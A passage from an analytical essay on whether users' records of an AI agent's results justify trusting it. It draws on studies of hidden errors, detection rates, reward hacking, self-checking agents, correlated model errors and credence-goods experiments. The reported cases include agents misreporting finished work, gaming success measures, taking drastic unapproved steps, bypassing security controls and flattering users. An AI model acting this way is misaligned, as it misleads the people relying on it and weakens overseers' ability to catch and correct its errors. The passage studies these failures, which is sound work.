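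By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the laboratory's tolerance and passed. For example, if five flies average 4, 9, 12, 15 and 20 millimetres per second, the group average is 12, the same as the third fly's. The same shortcut would probably fail on the next group of flies. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

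Unlike the participants at Microsoft, the team knew exactly which calculation the agent should have done at each step. They could check its work against those calculations instead of asking whether the whole process looked sensible.

Even a specialist can miss some errors this way. One of the laboratory's researchers gave the example of an agent moving data between two programming languages, one of which counts video frames from zero and the other from one. If the agent doesn't adjust for the difference, every label describing a fly's movement is off by one frame, but the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

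Passi and Singh describe selected cases from one laboratory, so their report can't show how often an agent gets a right number by a wrong method. Few users would read a whole trace to find out, because traces can be long. In another study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart.

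Reading the trace more selectively can help users find errors. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of agents reviewed finished tasks, such as screening CVs for a job. Each task contained an error, made either by the agent or by the person who wrote the request. Participants found more errors when they had a diagram of the agent's steps, and succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the flowchart's poor results at Microsoft, because this study compared the diagram with no diagram, and users could open each step to see its inputs and outputs.

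Users can also supervise an agent before it finishes the work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides reviewing finished work, these developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and monitored it as it ran.

### When users change what counts as correct

Participants in the first Microsoft study often changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. One asked for a table comparing several vendors after the main restaurant's website caused problems. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

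Users can sensibly change their criteria when they review an agent's result, because people learn what they want by seeing what is available. But they can also lower their standards to match what the agent delivered. If an agent finds five of six matching recipes, that is plenty for someone choosing a dinner, but a school cook who asked for every recipe containing peanuts needs the sixth.

Changing standards also make errors harder for researchers to count. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues judged each result by the participant's latest wishes, and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. The ten aquarium results were wrong even by this generous standard. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third the weekend price. There is no single right answer to check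 against until the user chooses one of these.

The agent's assumptions also varied between similar tasks. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, it assumed that the family lived in Washington state. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it assumed that the family lived out of state. A user who had checked the first result carefully would have had no reason to expect the opposite assumption in the second.

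### Failures that users recognise but don't recall

Mittal and colleagues looked for failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI tools, mostly for programming. They used an AI model to identify 4,367 posts that described at least one case of an agent behaving differently than its user expected. These posts reported 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds and seven groups.

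| Group | Number of kinds | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 3 | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 4 | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Misreporting | 4 | 17.3% | The agent reports updating 15 files but leaves one unchanged |
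| Misjudging its authority | 6 | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
| Breaking social norms | 4 | 6.8% | The agent flatters the user or sounds too certain |
| Exposing information | 1 | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Gaming a measure of success | 1 | 1.9% | The agent marks complaints as resolved before customers confirm it |

These shares don't show how common each failure is. People post about problems that annoyed them, and the AI model missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. The researchers also excluded cases in which an agent was unable to do the task. More importantly, people can't post about failures they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues therefore used the posts only to identify kinds of failure.

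They then surveyed 73 experienced users and first asked each to recall an example. Only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant type, and together the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Next, each person read descriptions of five kinds and said whether they had experienced them. Every kind was familiar to at least one person. Nobody had recalled excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced it.

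Asking for a single example limits how many kinds of failure can come up, and most people would not report flattery first. But across the 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure did not correlate with how often they recognised it from a description, so the failures users remember are a poor guide to the ones they have experienced.

The participants also rated how serious each kind of failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious kinds as harder to notice. The correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. For example, they considered bypassing a security control both very serious and hard to notice.

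These ratings are opinions about written scenarios. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and nobody in the survey had to find one. People may consider a failure serious partly because it is hard to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible, which is to be expected because people know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it. Only one person in 14 reported that an agent had exposed private information, but it may have happened to others without their knowledge.

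### Hidden defects and visible failures

To measure whether users detect errors, rather than ask them, researchers have to know where the errors are. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each had a coding agent complete six short tasks. Two of each person's tasks contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

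Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience using agents did no better, which is a reason not to treat the opinions of experienced users, such as those in the survey, as a measure of what they would catch.

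Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have found the defects they missed if they had spent longer. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. Those who caught one defect and missed the other generally reported checking more thoroughly on the task where they caught it.

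Obvious failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Each participant also had two tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the tests. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

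People also do better when they already know that something has gone wrong. In *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people reviewed screen recordings of three web tasks that an agent had failed to complete. All six found problems, such as search filters the agent had not applied, though they were unsure what had caused some of them. They took about five minutes per recording. Someone reviewing their own agent's work would have to spend similar time on successful tasks too, because they wouldn't know in advance which ones had failed.

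## How much trust a record of results can support

A user who misses an error accepts a bad result and also counts it as one of the agent's successes. After enough such results, an agent that often makes mistakes can have much the same record as one that rarely does. The main argument against outcome-based trust starts from this fact:

1. Outcome-based trust learns only from results that someone recognises as good or bad.
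2. On some tasks, people rarely recognise bad results.
3. On those tasks, good agents and poor ones therefore build up nearly the same record.
4. A record that a poor agent would probably also have is little reason to believe that an agent is good.

So on those tasks, a record without complaints can't by itself justify relying on an agent. The agent may still be excellent, and relying on it may be sensible, but the justification has to come from something else.

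### Twenty tasks without a visible failure

Let e be the agent's error rate and q the detection rate, which here includes errors that later events expose. The user then sees failures at the rate

visible failure rate = e × q

An agent that is wrong 20% of the time appears wrong 18% of the time if the user catches 90% of its errors, but only 2% of the time if the user catches 10% of them.

Suppose a user has either this agent or one that is wrong 2% of the time, doesn't know which, and sees no failures in twenty tasks. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, the user should multiply the odds in favour of the better agent by

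[(1 − 0.02q) / (1 − 0.20q)]²⁰

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the better agent shows no failure in twenty tasks | 70% | 96% |
| Chance that the worse agent shows no failure in twenty tasks | 2% | 67% |
| Factor by which the odds change | About 37 | About 1.4 |

A user who started with even odds should now be 97% sure of having the better agent if q is 0.9, but only 59% sure if q is 0.1. If q is 0.39, the share of hidden defects that programmers found and fixed in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, the user should be about 80% sure.

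A longer record can make up for weak detection. When q is 0.1, about 198 clean results provide as much evidence as 20 do when q is 0.9. If q is zero, no number of clean results is enough, because the factor is always 1.

In the first section, the manager's record of sixty tasks included no known failures among the reports and negotiations. Suppose there were twenty of these, and the manager had a 10% chance of detecting each failure. Even if the agent had gotten all twenty wrong, there would have been a 12% chance that the manager detected none of the failures.

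Users also rarely know what q is. Two visible failures in 100 tasks are consistent with an agent that is wrong 2.2% of the time if q is 0.9, or 20% of the time if q is 0.1. From the record, users can estimate only the product of the error rate and q. To estimate each separately, someone has to know where at least some of the errors are.

### Whether people can tell without being told

Users might sense that an agent is unreliable even if nobody tells them which results were wrong, for example because it contradicts itself or argues evasively. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such signs.

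Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's answer in every group, which showed how much its record affected its ability to persuade them.

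When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they accepted a consistently accurate assistant's view 67% of the time and a consistently wrong assistant's view 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they accepted the accurate assistant's view 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. The early conversations covered questions participants had felt most confident about, which should have made bad advice easier to spot.

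Feedback didn't make people fully cautious either. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants in the last conversation, though they had felt unsure about that conversation's question to begin with.

These assistants gave advice and did not carry out tasks, and five short conversations are not much experience. The researchers had also instructed the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible. When an agent delivers a script, by contrast, every crash gives the user feedback. The experiments support the claim that people learn only from results they recognise, but mainly for questions that people can't settle themselves.

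### Errors that come to light later

Some errors that nobody can recognise today will be obvious in a year. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can judge specialists, gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can say now whether it will happen, but anybody standing there on the day will know. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep coming true probably has expertise, since most such questions have too many possible answers for repeated lucky guesses to be likely.

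Suppose users detect 10% of an agent's wrong results at once, and each remaining error has a 5% chance of surfacing in any given month, perhaps through a customer's complaint or a tax inspection. After a year, q will be 51%, and twenty clean results will multiply the odds by about 7 instead of 1.4. An old record therefore supports more trust than a new one, as long as the company behind the agent hasn't replaced the model since.

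Someone also has to trace the error to the agent. Jones and colleagues point out that real outcomes often have several causes. An applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the cover letter was the reason. Users may never notice other errors, such as overpaying for a licence.

### Feedback from many users

A provider can pool results from thousands of users, which solves the problem of small samples. If users detect 10% of errors (q = 0.1), an agent that is wrong 20% of the time produces about 200 visible failures in 10,000 tasks, while one that is wrong 2% of the time produces about 20. But the provider is still measuring e × q, the error rate multiplied by the detection rate. If users detect only 1% of the worse agent's errors, that agent also produces about 20 visible failures.

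Pooling helps more if a few users check their results thoroughly. If they fully check 100 of the 10,000 tasks, they will find about 20 errors by the worse agent and two by the better one. This works only if their tasks are typical and they report what they find.

Providers can also use reported failures to improve their agents. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) cites a workflow, described by the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, in which people record each agent failure in a file of instructions and later use the corrections in training. Training on the corrections improves the agent, but it can improve the agent's record even more.

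Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes a week. Users detect 90% of the 60 obvious ones and 10% of the 40 subtle ones, so they detect 58 in total. The provider then eliminates 90% of the obvious mistakes. The agent now makes 46 mistakes a week, a drop of 54%, but users detect only about nine, a drop of 84%. The overall detection rate has fallen from 58% to 20% because most of the remaining mistakes are subtle.

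A good record can also lower the detection rate, q, by making people check less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured a similar effect among AI agents that could pay to check a teammate's work. The more capable agents reduced their checks on a teammate with a proven record by roughly 60% to 85%. If a user's detection rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for the same reason, the visible failures of an agent that is wrong 20% of the time will fall from 10% of tasks to 2%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

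### Correct results that look wrong

Users also reject good work. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant sometimes opened by arguing for the right answer when the participant had chosen the wrong one. In 19% of those conversations, the participant kept the wrong answer. Without feedback, they would presumably have concluded that the assistant had made a mistake.

If f is the probability that a user takes a correct result for a wrong one, then

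apparent failure rate = eq + (1 − e)f = f + e(q − f)

Only the last term depends on how good the agent is. With q at 0.1 and f at 0.05, an agent that is wrong 20% of the time appears wrong 6% of the time, and one that is wrong 2% of the time appears wrong 5.1% of the time. Twenty apparently clean results therefore multiply the odds that the agent is the better one by only 1.2.

If f equals q, all agents appear equally bad, and if f is higher than q, the better agent appears worse. The second case could occur when the right answer is surprising. A shopkeeper who believes that two successive discounts of 20% make 40% will reject the right price, which is 36% off, and approve the wrong one. On tasks that users can't judge, a run of complaints and a lack of them are therefore equally weak evidence of whether to trust an agent.

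### When little is at stake

A weak record may be enough if an error would do little harm. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, b is the benefit of a right result and ℓ the loss from a wrong one. If the alternative is to leave the task undone and the agent costs nothing to run, relying on it is worthwhile when

p / (1 − p) > ℓ / b

where p is the probability that the result is right. The table applies this to a user who initially thinks the two agents from the earlier example are equally likely.

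| What the user has seen | Probability that the next result is right | Largest loss worth risking for a benefit of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 89.0% | About $8 |
| Twenty clean results, q = 0.1 | 90.6% | About $10 |
| Twenty clean results, q = 0.9 | 97.5% | About $39 |

Someone who wants a playlist for a birthday party can reasonably rely on the agent in any of these cases, even with little justification, because the stakes are low. But low stakes don't make the record stronger evidence. With weak detection, nearly all of the 90.6% comes from the user's assumption, made before the first task, that the agent is wrong at most a fifth of the time.

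Too much caution also has drawbacks. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, the agents that kept verifying everything spent more on checks and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. But users need to be sure the stakes are low before they check less, because experienced users rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice.

### From checked tasks to unchecked ones

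An agent's good work on tasks that users can check, such as scripts and bookings, is some evidence of good work on reports, which are harder to check, because all of these tasks require it to understand a request and keep track of details. Goldman makes a similar inference about human experts, whose past successes suggest that they have a method that will also work on new questions in their field. But an agent may not be able to use the same method on both kinds of task. It can run a script, read the error message and try again, whereas a report on the Canadian market produces no error message. If the verifier's law holds, developers also find it easier to train models on checkable tasks, so users may be judging the agent by the work it does best. Performance can differ even within one report, where working links often lead to sources that don't support the claims. Zhu and Cai warn against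 using a demonstration of what a system can do to infer how often it will succeed, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a gap between average benchmark scores and reliable operation in the real world. Someone would have to check a fair number of reports to find out how well a record on bookings predicts their quality.

### Rewarding what users can see

Judging agents by visible results may also make the rest of their work worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees whose duties compete for the same time and attention. If the employer rewards the duties it can measure, employees shift effort to those duties from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more pieces of lower quality, or stop looking after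 the machines.

The harder one duty is to measure, the weaker the rewards for competing duties should be. A fixed wage may be the best contract even when the employer can measure some of the work well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving all the easily measured tasks to one employee, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

AI agents don't earn wages or get tired, but developers train them on scores, and each task has a limited budget of computation. Wang and Huang adapt the result by describing an agent as if it gave each quality of its work a weight:

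weight on a quality that the evaluation covers = λr + (1 − λ)w

weight on a quality that it does not cover = (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the user values the quality, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how far the evaluation, rather than the user's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a user cares equally about a report's prose and its coverage, but evaluators can score only the prose. If w and r are 1 and λ is 0.5, the agent gives prose a weight of 1 and coverage a weight of 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent will put 80% of its effort into prose and 20% into coverage, while the user would want an even split. Compared with an even split, the prose is 26% better and the coverage is 37% worse. The user is worse off overall, though only the improvement in prose is easy to see.

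Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but that conclusion depends on their assumptions. If training gave the agent exactly the user's aims, λ would be zero and the agent would split its effort evenly. The distortion shrinks if the same effort improves both qualities, as reading more sources might. It disappears if the evaluation covers everything that matters, which formal verification can sometimes achieve. A more capable model may do better on both qualities than an older one while still neglecting coverage. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice.

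Wang and Huang also conjecture that, because more capable agents produce more complex work, evaluators assess less of it accurately. If so, q would tend to fall as agents improved.

The result applies most clearly to how people choose between agents, because this requires no assumption about how agents spend their effort. Suppose one agent is wrong on 10% of tasks and users detect half of its errors. Another is wrong on 20%, but its errors are so plausible that users detect only a tenth of them. Users then see the first agent fail on 5% of tasks and the second on 2%. Customers who go by their own experience will switch to the worse agent, and a developer who picks the version with fewer complaints will make the same mistake.

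Rewarding an agent's own reports of success is even worse. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) found in experiments that a bonus without verification "buys claims, not work". Verifying every task raised the success rate from 54% to 63%, but the cost left whoever was paying for the work worse off.

### Trust where checking stops

In the argument so far, trust is a conclusion that people draw from results. Some philosophers instead associate trust with what people cannot check, since someone who could check everything would have no need to trust anyone.

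*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) describes trust as letting others take care of something one values, accepting that they could harm it but not expecting them to. This involves giving them discretion. Patients and householders have to let surgeons and plumbers decide what needs doing, and a bad plumber can pass off careless work as an honest judgment. Trust therefore makes people vulnerable to what Baier calls "not yet noticed harm". On this account, a low detection rate is a normal feature of trust and doesn't show that the trust is misplaced.

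This explains why people need trust, but not when trust is reasonable. Baier considers it reasonable only when there are good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. The best ground is that both sides care about the same thing, as a loving parent cares about a child's health. In *Trust*, a later series of lectures, Baier says trust also includes a belief in the other's competence.

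It is unclear whether an AI agent can have good will towards anyone. Baier distinguishes trust, which depends on another's good will, from mere reliance. Her example is Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. A user could rely on an agent in the same way. But unlike the neighbours, who could see when Kant was late, a user can't always see when an agent is wrong, so the record the user relies on may leave out some of the agent's errors.

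A user might instead trust the company that makes the agent, since Baier counts firms among those that people can trust. A company that wants to keep its customers has a good reason to prevent the failures they notice, but less reason to prevent the ones they miss, unless it cares about its customers for some other reason or expects those failures to become known eventually.

It is also hard to infer an assistant's motives from its results. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had made errors or had been following instructions to mislead them. Those with the consistently wrong assistant rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, even though the researchers had told the assistant to argue for false answers.

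Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that trust can rest on more than good will. A person can have good reasons to believe something because they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never seen the evidence and might not be able to assess it. Scientists are often in the same position. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, also defends the view that such trust can ground knowledge.

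This is the strongest case for relying on results that one can't check, but it requires the chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig also observes that a biased or dishonest expert is less of a problem for fellow experts, because they can test the arguments and will find the expert out. The layperson doesn't check, but other people can and sometimes do. If nobody ever checks an agent's reports on foreign markets, the agent's user has no such experts to depend on.

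Goldman argues that laypeople don't have to trust experts blindly, and suggests evidence they can use without being experts themselves. One kind is an expert's interests. In a study of research on new cancer drugs, 38% of the papers with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A user could ask whether a shopping agent's maker earns a commission from the shops the agent recommends. Goldman also warns that agreement between experts means less if they all rely on the same source. Two agents built on the same model may agree because they share a mistake.

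Zhu and Cai propose "justified delegation", which means giving agents more scope only where evidence supports five things: the origin of the information, limits on the agent's authority, detection of failures, safe recovery and human control. Knowing where a report's information came from can give the user more reason to think the report is right. A spending limit or a way to undo the work instead reduces the loss if the result is wrong, so the user needs less confidence in the agent. Audits and liability can also justify relying on the agent.

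In Hardwig's example, a patient who needs a heart specialist can't judge cardiology but can ask other doctors about the local cardiologists. The manager with the report on Canada could likewise ask whether people who know the Canadian market have checked a fair sample of the agent's reports, and how many errors they found.

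## Making results easier to check, and relying on them without checking

A user who can't verify the whole result of a task may still be able to verify its parts. Tomašev and colleagues base a rule on this idea, "contract-first decomposition", under which a user delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the user (or an agent acting for the user) splits the task and applies the same rule to each part. The splitting continues until every part can be verified with an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

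### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Splitting a task into parts can make its result much easier to check. The kitchen-fitting firm from an earlier section could ask its agent for a parts list, a price for each part and a total, instead of a single figure. A program could then compare the prices with the catalogue and recalculate the total, so an employee would only have to compare the parts list with the customer's measurements. However, someone has to write a success criterion for every part, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that for small routine tasks this kind of overhead can outweigh the task's value.

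They describe four ways to verify a part once the agent has delivered it.

| Form of verification | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The user examines the result or runs tests on it | Anything the user lacks the skill or access to judge |
| Third-party audit | An expert, a panel or a specialised AI agent examines it | The auditor's own mistakes |
| Cryptographic proof | The agent proves mathematically that a particular program ran correctly on particular data, without having to reveal the data | Whether that was the right program to run |
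| Consensus game | Several agents do the same task, and those that give the majority answer share a reward | Mistakes that most of the agents make |

The research report on Canada is a harder test of the rule. Suppose the manager splits it into 200 claims, each with a source. One claim correctly says that Canadians buy two million lamps a year online. Another correctly says that specialist lamp shops charge $90 on average. The agent multiplies the two and values the online market at $180 million. But lamps sold online cost $40 on average, so the online market is worth $80 million. Every part passes the check, because both claims match their sources and the multiplication is right. The report is still wrong because it combines figures about different goods.

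The manager could add a check that any two figures used together describe the same thing. However, 200 claims form 19,900 pairs, and nobody knows in advance which pairs matter. The check also would not reveal omissions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a benchmark on which agents cited the right evidence but still made the wrong forecast.

Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by reserving some parts of a task for people. The agent could collect and document the facts, and the manager could then decide whether they justify selling in Canada. This is safer than delegating the whole question, but the manager gets no help with what may be the hardest part.

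An agent may also be a poor judge of which parts of its work an automatic check can settle. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested models on 73 rules from a credit agent in commercial use, 24 of which required judgement. Every model tended to overstate what automatic checks could settle, though the size of the error is very uncertain because so few rules required judgement. A user who lets an agent plan its own checks should still look for tests that replace a judgement with something easier to measure.

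### Holding back the payment

Tomašev and colleagues also propose holding the agent's fee in escrow, where a neutral party or program keeps the money until the user accepts the work. The agent's side also puts down a deposit. The work counts as accepted unless the user challenges it within an agreed period and puts up a matching deposit. If automatic rules can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

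This gives the user some power over the seller, but it doesn't help the user notice errors. A flight booked for the wrong week is easy to spot and challenge. But in an earlier example, the deletion of forty customers came to light only in the third month, long after a two-week dispute period would have ended. In the proposed system, an error discovered that late lowers the agent's reputation score but does not refund the user. A longer dispute period would catch more errors but would delay payment for good work.

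### Random samples and planted errors

A user who checks only a random sample can calculate how much uncertainty remains. Suppose the manager picks 30 claims at random from a year of the agent's reports and finds that all 30 are right. If 10% of the agent's claims were wrong, the chance of this happening would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

A manager who checks 30 claims and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 10%. But even with an error rate of 5%, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about one time in five. To be as confident that the rate is below 1%, the manager would need to check about 300 claims and find no errors, because the chance of that result at a 1% error rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At ten minutes per claim, checking 30 claims takes five hours and checking 300 takes 50.

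These figures assume that the manager recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If the manager recognises only 60% of them, finding no errors in 30 claims is compatible with an error rate of about 16%. Sampling is also a poor way to find a single expensive mistake. A sample of 30 lines from the 200-line bank statement in the reconciliation example has only a 15% chance of including the unrecorded $560 payment. The firm would do better to check every large or unusual payment and sample the rest.

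Users can measure how good a check is by planting errors. Suppose a colleague adds 20 false claims to a copy of a report, and a reviewer finds 12 of them along with nine errors that the agent made. The reviewer's detection rate is about 60%, so the agent probably made about 15 errors (9 / 0.6), six of which the reviewer missed. The colleague can also delete a major competitor from the copy to test whether the reviewer notices omissions.

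A firm can also plant items with known answers in the work it gives the agent. If the agent sorts 1,000 invoices, including 50 whose categories an accountant has already confirmed, its mistakes on those 50 give an estimate of its error rate on the rest. This takes little extra work if the confirmed invoices come from an earlier year. But this method, like planting errors to test a reviewer, assumes that the planted items are as difficult as the real ones. If the planted errors are obvious, the test will overestimate how many real errors the reviewer catches.

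*Veritas* (2026) tested an AI auditor that looks for faults in the programs that score agents' answers on benchmarks. The auditor reported nothing wrong with a sound scoring program and found the defect planted in another. This is a sensible precaution but a weak test, because an auditor that finds only half of all defects would pass it half the time. The project also examined a benchmark scored by an AI model. On 72 of the 500 tasks, the model's verdict changed when it was given identical input again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

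### Agents that check their own work

Having an agent check its own work is often the way of checking that takes the least effort. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the state of the computer at that moment, and ran the benchmark's official tests on it. They compared the results with what the agent concluded from its own checks.

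The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time. Their checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those. Out of every 100 wrong solutions, the agents didn't notice about 39 and noticed but failed to fix another 31.

When an agent's checks found no fault, its solution was right only 52% of the time, partly because the tasks were hard. The agents passed 90% of right solutions and about 39% of wrong ones. At those rates, a pass would raise the probability that a solution is right from 30% to 50% on hard tasks, and from 90% to about 95% on easy ones. A user who reads "all checks passed" therefore has to know how often the agent succeeds at this kind of task to judge how likely the solution is to be right.

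Self-checking is still useful. The agents' success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points between their first complete solution and their final one. Their error reports were right 93% of the time, so users can usually believe an agent that says its work has a problem. How often the agents could repair an error ranged from 24% to 76%, depending on the agent. Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples of a stronger model checking and repairing their work, which raised their success rates by 10 to 17 points.

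### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

An obvious improvement is to have a different model do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on tasks such as sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

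If 70% of a model's answers are right, but 85% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. It shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check their answers while they work. One model family did this in 96% of its answers.

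Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. A checker that would have made the same mistake as the agent is likely to mark it as correct.

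Asking many models and taking the most common answer doesn't solve this problem, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

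Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, because they offer only a few ways to be wrong. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Reviewers saw only the finished work and had to find the errors.

| Who reviewed the work | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
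| Claude, once | 56 of 150 (37%) |
| GPT-5.4, once | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude, twice in separate sessions | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two reviews by Claude, but not significantly more than two by GPT-5.4. So the benefit may have come as much from using a better reviewer as from using a different one. Both models missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

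The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude's three rounds of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the table shows the best round. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The reviewers also raised many other points, some of which may have been real faults. But in 136 cases a reviewer from another company flagged a tool or feature as non-existent, perhaps only because the tool or feature was not in its training data.

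A second model is therefore worth adding if it is about as capable as the first, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that a result is right. Their disagreements are more useful because they show a person where to look, and the doctoral students in the section on research reports were good at settling such disagreements once they had the evidence. A user without that expertise will often have to side with one of the models, and the models may be unreliable judges. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a test in which AI judges were less than 55% accurate and weakest at verifying evidence.

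### An experiment with sellers who know more than buyers

When no check is practical, a user may still have reason to rely on a result if the seller would lose by delivering a bad one. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested which rules give sellers a reason to deliver good work. In the experiment, 936 students played a game in groups of four buyers and four sellers.

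In each of 16 rounds, a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. Sellers set a price for a minor treatment, which cost them 2 points to provide, and for a major one, which cost them 6. If a buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the problem was, chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. The major treatment solved either problem, and a solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

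The researchers switched four rules on and off in every combination, which made 16 versions of the game:

- Liability: the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- Verifiability: the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, so the seller had to charge the price for that treatment.
- Reputation: buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: buyers could choose among the four sellers.

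The table shows what happened with no rule and with each rule alone. The last column shows how often a seller gave a buyer with a major problem only the minor treatment.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of the possible gains from trade achieved | Buyer's average profit per round | Major problems left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 1.00 | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 1.06 | 60% |
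| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 0.75 | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 1.21 | 73% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 2.12 | None |

Only liability made buyers better off than if they had stayed out of the market. It also raised prices, but buyers gained more from having their problems solved than they lost by paying more. Adding competition to liability brought prices back down and more than doubled buyers' profit, to 4.56 points.

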